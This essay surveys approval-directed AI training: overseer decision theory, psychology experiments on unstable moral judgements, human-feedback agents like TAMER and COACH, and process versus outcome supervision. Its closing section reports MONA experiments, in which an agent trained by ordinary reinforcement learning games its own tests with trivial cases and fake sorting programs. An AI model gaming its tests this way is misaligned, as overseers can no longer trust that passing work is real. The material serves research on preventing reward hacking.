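If the overseer sees which boxes the agent takes but never learns how much money it got, her decision theory determines what the agent does. If she reasons evidentially, she gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The agent maximizes its score, which depends only on its choice, so it takes one box even if it is a causal theorist. If she reasons causally and thinks there was an even chance of the million being there, she gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both. The agent then takes both, even if it is an evidential theorist.

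Suppose the overseer sees the money and gives a score equal to the amount. She has nothing left to estimate, so the choice depends on the agent's decision theory and not on hers. An evidential agent takes one box because it regards doing so as a sign that a high score is coming. A causal agent takes both because it reasons that the money is already there or not.

Oesterheld proves this for every combination of the two theories. Christiano had stated the part about an overseer who sees only the action in 2014, without a proof. That part gives designers another reason to have the overseer rate actions before any results come in, if they want people to make these judgements rather than build a decision theory into the agent. Oesterheld notes that rating actions this early makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning, the same handicap Ngo describes. There is no such clear division when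 the overseer sees both the action and some of its results, and the designers would need to make sure that her decision theory and the agent's agree.

Problems like Newcomb's may be more common for software than for people, because anyone with a copy of a program can predict what it will do by running it. Oesterheld's proof covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. It assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows and scores actions by expected benefit, so it does not cover an overseer who simply disapproves of lying. It also relies on standard causal diagrams, which leave out the link between two copies of a program that reach the same decision because they run the same code. Oesterheld expected the result to extend to such copies but did not prove it.

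## Experiments on how people judge cases and principles

Several of the proofs about approval assume that the overseer's ratings are accurate. Psychologists and philosophers have tested a similar assumption by comparing people's verdicts on particular cases with the principles they accept. Their experiments provide evidence about whether case judgements are reliable, but "reliable" can mean stable, shared by other people, or correct.

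Suppose the owner of the printing firm scores a draft email 0.6. Her judgement is stable if she would give the draft about the same score next month, or after reading a different file first. It is shared if other sensible people would score the draft about the same, and correct if the email deserves 0.6. Stability and agreement don't prove that she is right, because a prejudiced owner may give the same unfair score every time, and neighbours who share her prejudice will agree with her. But if she gives the same draft two different scores, at least one of them must be wrong.

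### Bill and the two jazz singers

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) asked students at the University of Utah to imagine Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. Some students had to say whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible.

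The two majority answers contradict each other, because Bill can't be fully responsible if nobody in his universe can be. No student had to face the contradiction, because each answered only one of the two questions. But Nichols and Knobe assigned the questions at random, so the two groups were probably much alike. Since 72% and 86% add up to 158%, at least 58% of such students would contradict themselves if they answered both questions separately.

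Part of the gap came from how the story was told. When Nichols and Knobe cut it to a single sentence and asked only whether Bill could be responsible, the share saying yes fell to 50%. That is still well above the 14% who said yes to the general question, but this comparison involved only 41 students.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill explained the difference. In a further test, they asked only concrete questions, each about a particular man, and varied the crime. Most students said that in Universe A a man who cheats on his taxes could not be fully responsible for it, but a clear majority said that a man who stalks and rapes a stranger could be. Concreteness alone cannot explain why the answers of the 44 students in this comparison differed.

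If anger distorts judgement, the verdict on Bill is much weaker evidence. Nichols and Knobe leaned towards this explanation but did not consider it settled, because emotion may also be part of how people normally recognise wrongdoing. They cited research in which people with impaired emotions gave bizarre answers to moral questions. They also pointed out that a distorted process can still reach a true conclusion.

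We can't tell which question students judged more accurately without settling whether people in Universe A can be responsible, which philosophers dispute. If they can, 28% of the students were wrong about Bill and 86% were wrong about the general question. If they can't, those figures are 72% and 14%. Nichols and Knobe explained the conflict to 19 people and asked which claim they would keep. Ten kept the general claim and nine kept the verdict on Bill.

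Freiman and Nichols, in *Is Desert in the Details?*, found a similar gap in judgements about money. Some participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that people who earn more solely because of genetic advantages deserve the extra money. The average was 2.78. Others read about Amy and Beth, jazz singers who practise equally hard. Beth was born with a better voice, so she draws bigger audiences and earns more. Agreement that Beth deserves the extra money averaged 4.57, and agreement for a similar story about two jugglers averaged 4.86.

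Psychologists often report the gap between two groups as Cohen's d, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The results for the singers and jugglers are about 0.9 and 1.1, but each comparison involved only 32 people, so the true effects could be much smaller.

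Beth's story also includes details that the general statement leaves out. She works as hard as Amy, and her audiences choose to pay to hear her. Someone who thinks these facts matter can give Beth a higher score without being inconsistent. Part of the gap may therefore come from people noticing relevant details, as a defender of case judgements would hope.

Freiman and Nichols considered arguments for trusting each kind of answer and did not choose between them. A general question removes distracting details and arouses less emotion, but people get most of their moral practice on particular cases. Freiman and Nichols compare this with grammar. Many English speakers would probably accept a rule that a name must come before any pronoun referring to it. They also accept "Before he went to the dance, John greased his hair", which breaks the rule, and linguists trust their judgement of the sentence.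 The comparison supports the idea that people have more skill with cases than they can put into words. It gives less support to the idea that their verdicts are correct, because what competent speakers accept largely determines what is grammatical, while a whole community can be wrong about what people deserve.

### Judges and the letter of the law

In 2020, researchers reported experiments in which lay people and professional judges in Brazil considered legal disputes described in more or less detail. Both groups sometimes reached one conclusion about a concrete case and the opposite conclusion about the same issue stated in general terms. This happened with broad principles, such as human dignity, and with narrow rules. The difference between the two kinds of judgment was largest among people who scored high on an empathy questionnaire.

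The researchers also had people consider the general question and the case together, or one after the other, to see whether they would still answer them differently. They found no single pattern. Lay people and experts responded differently, and the later experiments did not fully confirm the earlier ones.

The gap might have been specific to Brazil, where leading judges openly put justice above the wording of a rule. Another team therefore repeated the test in Poland, where judges keep much closer to the text. It recruited 72 judges, 183 law students and 86 people without legal training. In one dispute, the state pays only for medicines on an official list unless the health minister agrees to an exception. Some participants considered whether courts should overturn the minister's refusals when patients need an unlisted medicine. Others read about an unnamed woman who needed one and could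 not afford it, and a third group read the same case with her name, age and home town included.

Across four such disputes, an estimated 36% of participants favoured overturning the official decision when asked the general question, 44% when asked about an unnamed person and 48% when asked about a named one. The team found no sign that legal training or Poland's stricter legal culture reduced the effect. More empathetic participants were slightly more willing to intervene, but they were also more willing in the general questions, so the Polish results give less support to empathy as the explanation.

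A gap of 12 percentage points is much smaller than the one Nichols and Knobe found, and most Polish participants would probably have given the same answer either way. But the result makes it hard to argue that a firm could solve the problem by hiring experienced overseers. An overseer may believe that every late customer should get the same reminder and still approve an exception for each customer whose story she reads.

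### One-off decisions and rules

The exceptions in those disputes favoured a person in need, but *Should you save the more useful?* (Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen, 2021) found cases where considering a single decision made people less inclined to treat everyone equally. The paper reports eight experiments with a total of 2,310 participants. In the first, British participants imagined that a volcano had erupted on an island and that they had time to save only Allen, a doctor who can perform a rare kind of life-saving heart surgery, or Bob, who has been unemployed for a long time. Their willingness to prioritise Allen averaged 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. Other participants considered a government policy of saving the more socially useful person in such emergencies, and their support averaged 3.80, a large difference (d = 0.93).

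Caviola and colleagues still found a gap (d = 0.73) when the government made the decision in both versions, so people trusting themselves more than a government does not fully explain it. The gap also appeared when they replaced the doctor and the unemployed man with a firefighter and a telemarketer, or with a generous donor and a homeless person.

Another possible explanation is that people worry about where a rule will lead. In later experiments with American participants, a hospital had one kidney and two patients who needed it. Some participants considered a decision about those two patients only, some considered a rule that the hospital would adopt because of those patients and apply to later ones, and some considered a rule adopted before any such case arose. Caviola and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a much narrower rule, which applied only when a doctor and an unemployed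 person had the same medical need and were otherwise similar, and when there was no other reason against it. The same participants also judged a rescue from a burning building.

| Situation | Participants | One-off decision | Rule prompted by a real case | Rule made in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, broad rule | 228 | 5.18 | 4.41 | 3.28 |
| Kidney, narrow rule | 333 | 5.10 | 4.23 | 3.91 |
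| Burning building, narrow rule | the same 333 | 5.08 | 4.00 | 3.68 |

People supported the narrow rule less than the one-off decision, even though the rule covered only cases like that one. In a separate experiment, people also showed little support for a rule that the government would cancel the next day, before anyone could apply it to other patients. Caviola and colleagues therefore doubted that fear of future consequences explained the whole effect. They suspected that people object in principle to ranking lives and tolerate it only when a decision is unavoidable.

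Participants thought the one-off decision implied unequal moral worth almost as strongly as the rule did, although the two may deserve different treatment because unemployed people can learn from a published rule that they come second. The gap between people's judgments of the decision and the rule also shrank when they saw both side by side, which suggests that many could not fully justify it to themselves.

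People gave more weight to the lives a surgeon might save when they faced one decision, and more weight to equality when they considered a policy. These results don't fit the idea that concrete cases make people emotional while principles make them calculate. Philosophers who distrust intuitions about cases because those intuitions conflict with calculation would have to explain why people's judgments were closer to calculation when they faced one decision.

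This gap is a particular problem for approval-directed training, because ratings of single emails shape the assistant's general practice. Suppose that on a busy afternoon the owner of the printing firm approves of answering her largest customer first. After a few such ratings, the assistant may always keep small customers waiting, a policy she would have refused to adopt. She could guard against this by rating each email as if the assistant would do the same in every similar case, which would bring her much closer to judging a principle.

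Whether people score an action alone or compare it with an alternative also affects what they value. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, studied choices between causing some harm to prevent more and letting the greater harm happen. In an example Bartels discusses from earlier research, opening a dam would kill two species of fish downstream and save twenty upstream. Bartels found that people's moral rules against causing harm influenced their approval when they judged a decision by itself. When they judged both options together, their approval depended on the total amount of harm and not on whether the harm was caused or allowed.

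In Christiano's protocol, the operator scores one proposal at a time, while developers who use RLHF often ask people to compare two answers. If Bartels's finding carries over to such ratings, the same people could teach an agent different values depending on the method.

### Does abstract thinking make people harsher?

An overseer could correct for the effect of abstraction if it always pushed moral judgement in the same direction. Construal level theory seemed to predict that direction. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space or other ways. In 2008, Tal Eyal and colleagues reported that Israeli participants judged misdeeds more harshly when they imagined them at a distance. They argued that distance makes people think of the moral principle and overlook mitigating details.

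Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found the opposite in the United States. They had 34 students write either how they would stay healthy, to make them think concretely, or why, to make them think abstractly. The students then judged acts such as cheating in an exam and cooking the family dog after a car had killed it. On a scale where 5 was the harshest rating, the concrete group averaged 3.67 and the abstract group 2.55, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. Three more experiments, each with 32 to 46 students, gave similar results. In one, concrete thinking also made students rate good deeds more highly.

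In a fifth experiment, Gong and Medin repeated one of the original Israeli studies. They report that students again judged nearby misdeeds more harshly, but the averages printed beside that claim show the reverse, so the experiment is poor evidence for either side. Eyal repeated two of Gong and Medin's experiments in Israel. One result leaned toward Gong and Medin's finding but was not statistically significant, and the other showed little effect.

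Later work has weakened the theory behind the dispute. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested it with 11,775 people at 78 laboratories. Distance in time changed abstract thinking by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and distance in space changed it by 0.04, compared with 0.55. The study did not measure moral judgement, so it doesn't settle whether Eyal or Gong and Medin were right. But if distance barely changes how abstractly people think, abstract thinking is unlikely to explain why distance would make them harsher.

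These effects did not hold up, and Freiman and Nichols used samples just as small, so their results also call for caution. The broader finding that people answer general and concrete questions differently has held up better. It appeared in both the Polish and Brazilian studies, and a project involving many laboratories replicated some of the experiments on it. The direction in which concreteness will shift people's answers to a new question remains uncertain, so an overseer can't apply a standard correction.

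### The same case in a different order or in other words

A case judgement is also unstable if it depends on what the judge read just before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested this with professional philosophers and a comparison group of academics from other fields. They varied the order of cases about a runaway trolley. They also varied the wording of a problem, based on one by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. Officials can describe the same programme as saving 200 of them or as letting 400 die, and people tend to like it better when it is described as saving 200.

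Order and wording both substantially affected the philosophers' answers, at least as much as the other academics'. The effects were no weaker among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues. An early draft of the paper, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, notes that Schwitzgebel and Cushman had already found in 2012 that philosophers were as affected by order as other people.

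Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case or different ways to describe it. This did not reduce the effects, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that overseers will judge well if they just stop to think. The result applies less to Christiano's Hugh, who has plenty of time and help, than to a tired owner working through a hundred emails. Trolley cases are also deliberately difficult, and order might matter less when the owner reads a plainly rude email.

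The effects of order are easier to deal with than the effects of wording. If the owner reads files in a random order, a harsh case will sometimes come before a given kind of email and sometimes after it, and the effects will tend to cancel out. Wording is harder because the assistant may choose it. If the assistant proposes to settle a $1,200 debt for $800, it can describe the plan as recovering $800 or as giving up $400. If the owner scores the first description higher, training will favour that description whether or not the settlement is wise. She could require every proposal to state both figures, but she would have to know which choices of wording affect her.

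Experiments on order and wording usually compare groups, so they show how far the average answer moves but not how often one person would answer the same question differently. To measure that, researchers have to show someone the same case twice, far enough apart that she doesn't just remember her first answer. None of the experiments described here did so.

In training, random changes of mind do less damage than a consistent bias. Suppose the owner's scores for one kind of email vary randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average of 100 scores will typically be off by only 0.04, which is 0.4 divided by the square root of 100. But if a flattering phrase adds 0.1 to every score, the average will still be 0.1 too high.

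### How far people agree

The experiments also give some idea of how widely people share their judgements. In Nichols and Knobe's study, two students picked at random from those who answered the general question would agree about 76% of the time (the chance that both say no, 0.86 × 0.86, plus the chance that both say yes, 0.14 × 0.14). Two students who read the long story about Bill would agree about 60% of the time, and two who read the short one would agree only half the time, no better than chance.

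People in that study agreed more about the principle than about the case, unlike the research commissioners Toulmin described. Caviola and colleagues found more agreement about cases. In their first experiment, answers about saving Allen had a standard deviation of 1.21, compared with 1.88 for answers about the government policy. One-off decisions also produced less disagreement than rules in nearly all of the next five experiments. Neither cases nor principles seem to produce more agreement in general. The commissioners had also discussed their cases for a long time, whereas these participants answered alone.

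Some disagreement depends on who is judging. One group of researchers found that extraversion, an inherited tendency to be outgoing, helped predict whether expert philosophers thought people could be responsible in a universe like Bill's. Choosing expert overseers would not remove such differences, though a larger and more varied group would at least reveal them.

Averaging the group's scores can hide the differences between people. The average answer about the government policy was 3.80, close to the neutral point of 4. But Caviola and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.88, not far below the 2 that would result if answers were spread evenly across all seven points. Many participants must have felt strongly, in opposite directions. An agent trained on the average would act as if people had no strong views about the policy.

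To measure whether judgements are correct, researchers need an answer they can check independently, and there is no agreed answer about Bill's guilt or Beth's earnings. They can come closer to measuring correctness when people rate steps towards a goal that anyone can verify has been reached, such as solving a mathematical problem or guiding a simulated robot to a target.

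## Experiments in which people rated an agent's individual steps

Five years before Christiano described Arthur and Hugh, Knox and Stone (2009), two computer scientists at the University of Texas, had people train agents by judging single moves. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, they named their method TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to praise what it has just done or another to criticise it.

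### Teaching Tetris with two keys

A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's signal for each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Suppose it predicts 0.2 for dropping a piece where it leaves a gap, and the trainer presses the key for bad, which counts as −1. The prediction was 1.2 too high, so the agent lowers it by a fraction of that, perhaps to 0.08. The agent doesn't adjust its prediction when the trainer presses nothing, because she may have stopped paying attention.

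The agent never adds up the signals it expects later, so this is myopic training. Knox and Stone justified it much as Christiano later did, by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. But the trainer sees the action carried out, so her signal can reflect its immediate result.

In Tetris, the player fits falling pieces into rows, and each complete row disappears. Nine people, some of whom could not program, trained agents to play. Instructions that Knox and Stone published separately allowed about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the real training. By their third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 rows. A comparable program that learned from the game's score needed about 120 games to reach 50 rows.

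Other programs eventually did far better. After thousands of games, two that searched for good strategies without human help were clearing several hundred thousand lines a game. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. They may have reached the limit of their own judgement or of the simple formula the agent used to predict it, but the experiment doesn't show which.

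Knox and Stone also had nineteen people train a simulated car to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for people to judge single actions, so the program spread the feedback from each key press over the actions the car had taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. On average, these agents did better at first than agents trained automatically, and about as well later. Even in this simple task, the results depended on the quality of the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers stayed ahead of the automatically trained agents throughout, while those with the five worst fell somewhat behind the better of the automatically trained agents.

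Trainers can also produce an agent that plays better than they do. *Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the simple formula with a neural network and had nine people each spend fifteen minutes training an agent to play a bowling video game. Every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. The trainers had played only two full games each, so the standard was not high, but the result supports Hubinger's point that judging work is easier than producing it.

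### Praise that fades

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested the idea in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

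The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. On the first two walks, some participants saw a bad dog that went straight through the green squares, some saw an alright dog that avoided them by a roundabout route, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest clean route. On the third walk, every dog took the roundabout route. Participants praised or criticised the first step of that walk depending on what the dog had done before. The step got an average of +9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

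MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles what researchers call the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as it usually does. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the agent might take in that situation, weighted by how often it takes them. So the advantage of action a is Q(s, a) minus V(s).

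Suppose the owner of the printing company values a firm demand to a flooded customer at 2, a friendly reminder at 6 and an offer of instalments at 8. In January her assistant sends demands 80% of the time and reminders 20%, so the average value of its emails is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. A reminder then has an advantage of 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, and she praises it warmly. By March the assistant always sends reminders, so the average is 6, a reminder has an advantage of 0, and she says nothing. By June it offers instalments 90% of the time and sends reminders 10%, for an average of 7.8. A reminder now has an advantage of −1.8, so she criticises it, though she praised it in January.

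The formula captures the general pattern better than it fits the data on the dogs. A dog repeating its usual roundabout route has an advantage of zero, yet people who saw this rated it −18.3. The formula also implies that the good dog that got worse should score lower than the dog repeating its route. It scored slightly higher, although the difference may be due to chance.

An agent that treats each signal as a fixed score can unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. Using TAMER, the trainer rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw the ball, then taught it to approach the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The earlier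 burst of rewards had led the robot to predict a high reward for staying, and the single small reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the signals, which causes a different problem. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents trained this way often fell into "positive reward cycles", repeating a loop of actions that brought more praise than criticism. Suppose the owner gives −1 for a rude draft and +3 when the assistant softens it, but no longer praises drafts that are polite from the start. An assistant that maximises its total gets 2 each time it writes a rude draft and then softens it, but nothing for being polite from the start. Myopic training does not credit the rude draft with the praise that follows.

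In their own method, COACH, praise makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves the agent unchanged, so the agent doesn't unlearn a behaviour when praise for it fades. If the signals equal the advantages, the agent settles on behaviour that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) includes a convergence proof for a version in which each signal also affects earlier actions. COACH taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER managed three of them, but the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors.

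In approval-directed training, shifting standards matter most when developers pool ratings from different times. On any one day, the owner subtracts the same average from every option, so her ratings still put the options in the right order. But a reward model trained on her whole year of ratings could rank reminders above offers of instalments, because she gave a reminder +3.2 in January and an offer of instalments only +0.2 in June. She can avoid this by comparing drafts side by side, or by rescoring a few old drafts whenever she scores new ones.

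### Marking each line of a solution

When language models began to write out their reasoning, researchers could treat each line of a solution as an action and have people rate it. Rating each step instead of only the final result is called process supervision. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared process supervision with rating only the final result on primary-school arithmetic problems.

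The researchers counted both wrong final answers and right answers whose working contained a mistake. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly answered 12, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

Human raters saw the problem, a correct worked solution and the model's attempt, and marked the first serious mistake. The cleaned data contained 9,856 step labels on 1,560 attempts. Uesato and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model that predicts whether the steps so far are correct. They trained a second reward model using only final answers, counting every step as good if the attempt ended in the right answer.

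One of their training methods comes close to approval-directed training. For each line, the language model wrote 96 candidates. The program kept the one that the step-trained reward model scored highest, then continued from there. The language model then learned to write lines like the ones the program had kept. In the results below, the systems also wrote 96 complete solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to help choose one.

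| How the language model learned | Reward model | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Answer-trained | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Answer-trained | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from the reward model | Answer-trained | 12.7% | 3.4% |
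| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from the reward model | Step-trained | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training directly on final answers left many more hidden mistakes than the other methods. But human step labels brought little benefit over a reward model trained without them. The small differences in the last column are not meaningful, because raters often disagreed. The 3.8% would be 0.5% if both raters had to see a mistake, and 7.1% if one was enough.

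Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model trained on final-answer labels had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They warned against expecting the same result in other domains. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but an assistant may get better satisfaction scores by manipulating its users.

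Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with far more human labour in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first released in 2023. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems. Raters marked each step positive, negative or neutral. For each of 500 test problems, a model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers. Taking the most common answer solved 69.6%.

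The gain of 5.8 percentage points is the difference between two reward models trained on very different data. The model trained on final answers had about ten times as many solutions, while the raters who labeled steps had concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model learned from the same solutions, and the model trained on step labels again did clearly better. The large reward model supplied the labels for this experiment because human labels would have cost too much.

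The experiment is strong evidence that people's step ratings can teach a reward model to recognise good work. But Lightman and colleagues never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment is not direct evidence about training agents.

### The return to checking answers

Less than two years after that paper first appeared, a model trained in the opposite way surpassed its results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It was rewarded for correct final answers and for using the required format, and nobody rated its steps. During training, its score on a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished model, R1, also learned from examples and human-style preferences. It solved 97.3% of a 500-problem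 selection from the benchmark that Lightman and colleagues had used, with one attempt at each problem instead of their 1,860.

The two projects started from different language models, so this isn't a fair test of step ratings against answer checks, but it does show that a developer can train a model to excel at mathematics without step ratings. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored steps or answers, because it had found that models learn to exploit their errors during large-scale training. A program that compares an answer with the known solution is much harder to fool. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek had tried step ratings early on and also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, or to tell whether a given step is correct.

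Uesato and colleagues had warned that outcome training can produce reasoning people struggle to follow, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly less accurate. For requests with no checkable answer, DeepSeek still relied on learned models of what makes a response helpful or safe. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

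Human labels are expensive, so researchers found ways to compute step ratings instead, as *MM-PRM* (2025) describes. A program takes a partial solution, has a model finish it several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the last step of the partial solution scores 0.75. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes the same shift from human or AI feedback towards rewards derived from success. These scores apply to individual steps, but they are predictions of outcomes, based on observed outcomes, so they are not approval in the sense that Farquhar and colleagues require.

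A model can even learn to check steps when it is rewarded only for judging final answers. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model was trained this way on 3,200 solutions, labelling every step and then judging whether the final answer was right. It scored 85.2 out of 100 on a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, higher than every purpose-trained step checker in the comparison and some much larger general models. This strengthens Uesato and colleagues' finding that, in mathematics, answer labels contain much of the information that human step labels were meant to supply.

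Rewarding steps can still improve training. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that training on outcome rewards alone made a model worse at abductive reasoning (inferring the most likely explanation). Giving the steps even a fifth of the weight in the reward fixed this. The step reward measured how well the model's reasoning matched a known correct path, so again no human judged the steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that step feedback can produce overly long or unnecessary reasoning unless something constrains the solution as a whole.

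*VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying mainly on learned step ratings, for the same reason as DeepSeek, and combines them with a check of the final answer. Recent evidence favours using such a check where one exists, with step ratings as a supplement. The safety argument for step ratings is that they leave an agent with less to gain from tampering with later feedback. Arithmetic problems offer little chance to test this argument, but the MONA experiments were designed to test it.

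### Rating agents that use tools

An AI agent's mistakes, such as sending the wrong email or deleting a file, may do lasting damage, unlike a mistaken line of algebra. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people rate 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts by AI agents to search the web, use software and deal with customers. The raters gave a step +1 if it was correct and helped, 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a mistake, they also gave −1 to every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

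Two raters working separately gave the same label to 89.1% of the steps. They would have agreed on roughly 53% by chance, since most steps fell into one or two categories. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, which is good for such varied work.

Models were less reliable raters. The best of the twenty that Fan and colleagues tested agreed with the human labels on 81.6% of steps, but correctly identified the first wrong step, or that there was none, in only 65.8% of attempts. The two models they examined in detail gave too many positive labels and had particular trouble with neutral steps. Whether a web search was useful often depends on what the agent does with the results, which supports Ngo's complaint that an overseer who judges early lacks information. A firm that replaced its human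 raters with a model that gives too many positive labels could end up approving a good deal of harmful work.

Even imperfect step ratings helped choose between finished attempts. When an agent made eight attempts at a research question, selecting first by predicted success and then by step ratings worked better than using predicted success alone for all five models tested. The best result rose from 56.6% to 64.2%. But the reported percentages are all consistent with a test of only 53 questions, on which that gain would be four more correct answers.

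*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that data-analysis agents trained with step rewards scored 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, higher than agents trained only on outcomes. The outcome-trained agents stopped improving after about 200 rounds, by which time they had largely stopped varying what they tried. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes, however, that most research on step ratings still concerns formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is right. For other agents, researchers have to estimate the quality of a single action from the eventual outcome, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

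### Steps that raters cannot check

The raters in these experiments had a great deal of help. Uesato and colleagues showed them a full correct solution. Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer, and accepted only raters who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 sample problems. Fan and colleagues hired people with computing degrees and, after raters in trial runs found the harder tasks ambiguous, provided official solutions and the opinions of three AI models.

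When a separate group rated 100 of the same attempts without seeing the models' assessments, 84.06% of their labels matched the originals. People can therefore give consistent and useful ratings of single steps without help from an AI model, at least when they are competent and know roughly what the result should be. None of these studies measured how much worse they would do without knowing the answer. An overseer of an agent more capable than herself would often not know the answer and would have no worked solution to consult. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip. Anyone can reward a layout for using less power, but rating each decision behind it takes detailed expert knowledge.

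Researchers could test this on problems with known answers by hiding the answers from some raters and counting the mistakes they still catch. They could not test moral judgement this way, because there is no agreed answer to hide. The tasks here had agreed goals, such as clearing lines or solving an equation, and raters judged whether a step served them. The customer-service tasks came closest to raising a moral question, since a step could get −1 for breaking the company's policy, but raters there were applying a written rule rather than deciding what the company owed a customer.

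## Experiments on whether approval prevents reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues built tasks in which an early action can make a later reward easier to collect in a way the designers would not want. They compared what agents learned under ordinary reinforcement learning and under MONA, which trains each action only on its own rating.

A multi-step reward hack is a strategy that earns a high reward through two or more steps, where every step is necessary and none is enough alone. A single-step hack needs only one bad action, such as flattering the rater.

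In the two tasks that used language models, both kinds of agent received the same rewards after the same steps. For MONA, the researchers split each recorded attempt into separate one-step attempts before updating the agent, so the first action got no credit for the reward that followed the second. Any difference in what the agents learned therefore came from this split. The overseers were language models and formulas, so the experiments test the training method but provide little evidence about human judgement.

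### Tests that are easy to pass

The first task, writing short Python programs, imitated a situation in which developers can't fully check an agent's work and rely on the agent to help evaluate it. The agent, a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output that a correct program should give. It then wrote the program and was rewarded based on the share of its own tests that the program passed.

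A separate, unchanging copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1. Its instructions were to check whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests together covered the problem. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation, and measured the agents' real ability with better tests that the agents never saw. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement during training, they told the agent that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

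After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. This program passed all ten tests. Sorting the list would have taken eight more characters, and the reward included a penalty of 0.002 per character, so the program scored 0.016 more than a correct one. Later in training, the ordinary agent wrote programs that always returned one fixed answer. For the same sorting problem, the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

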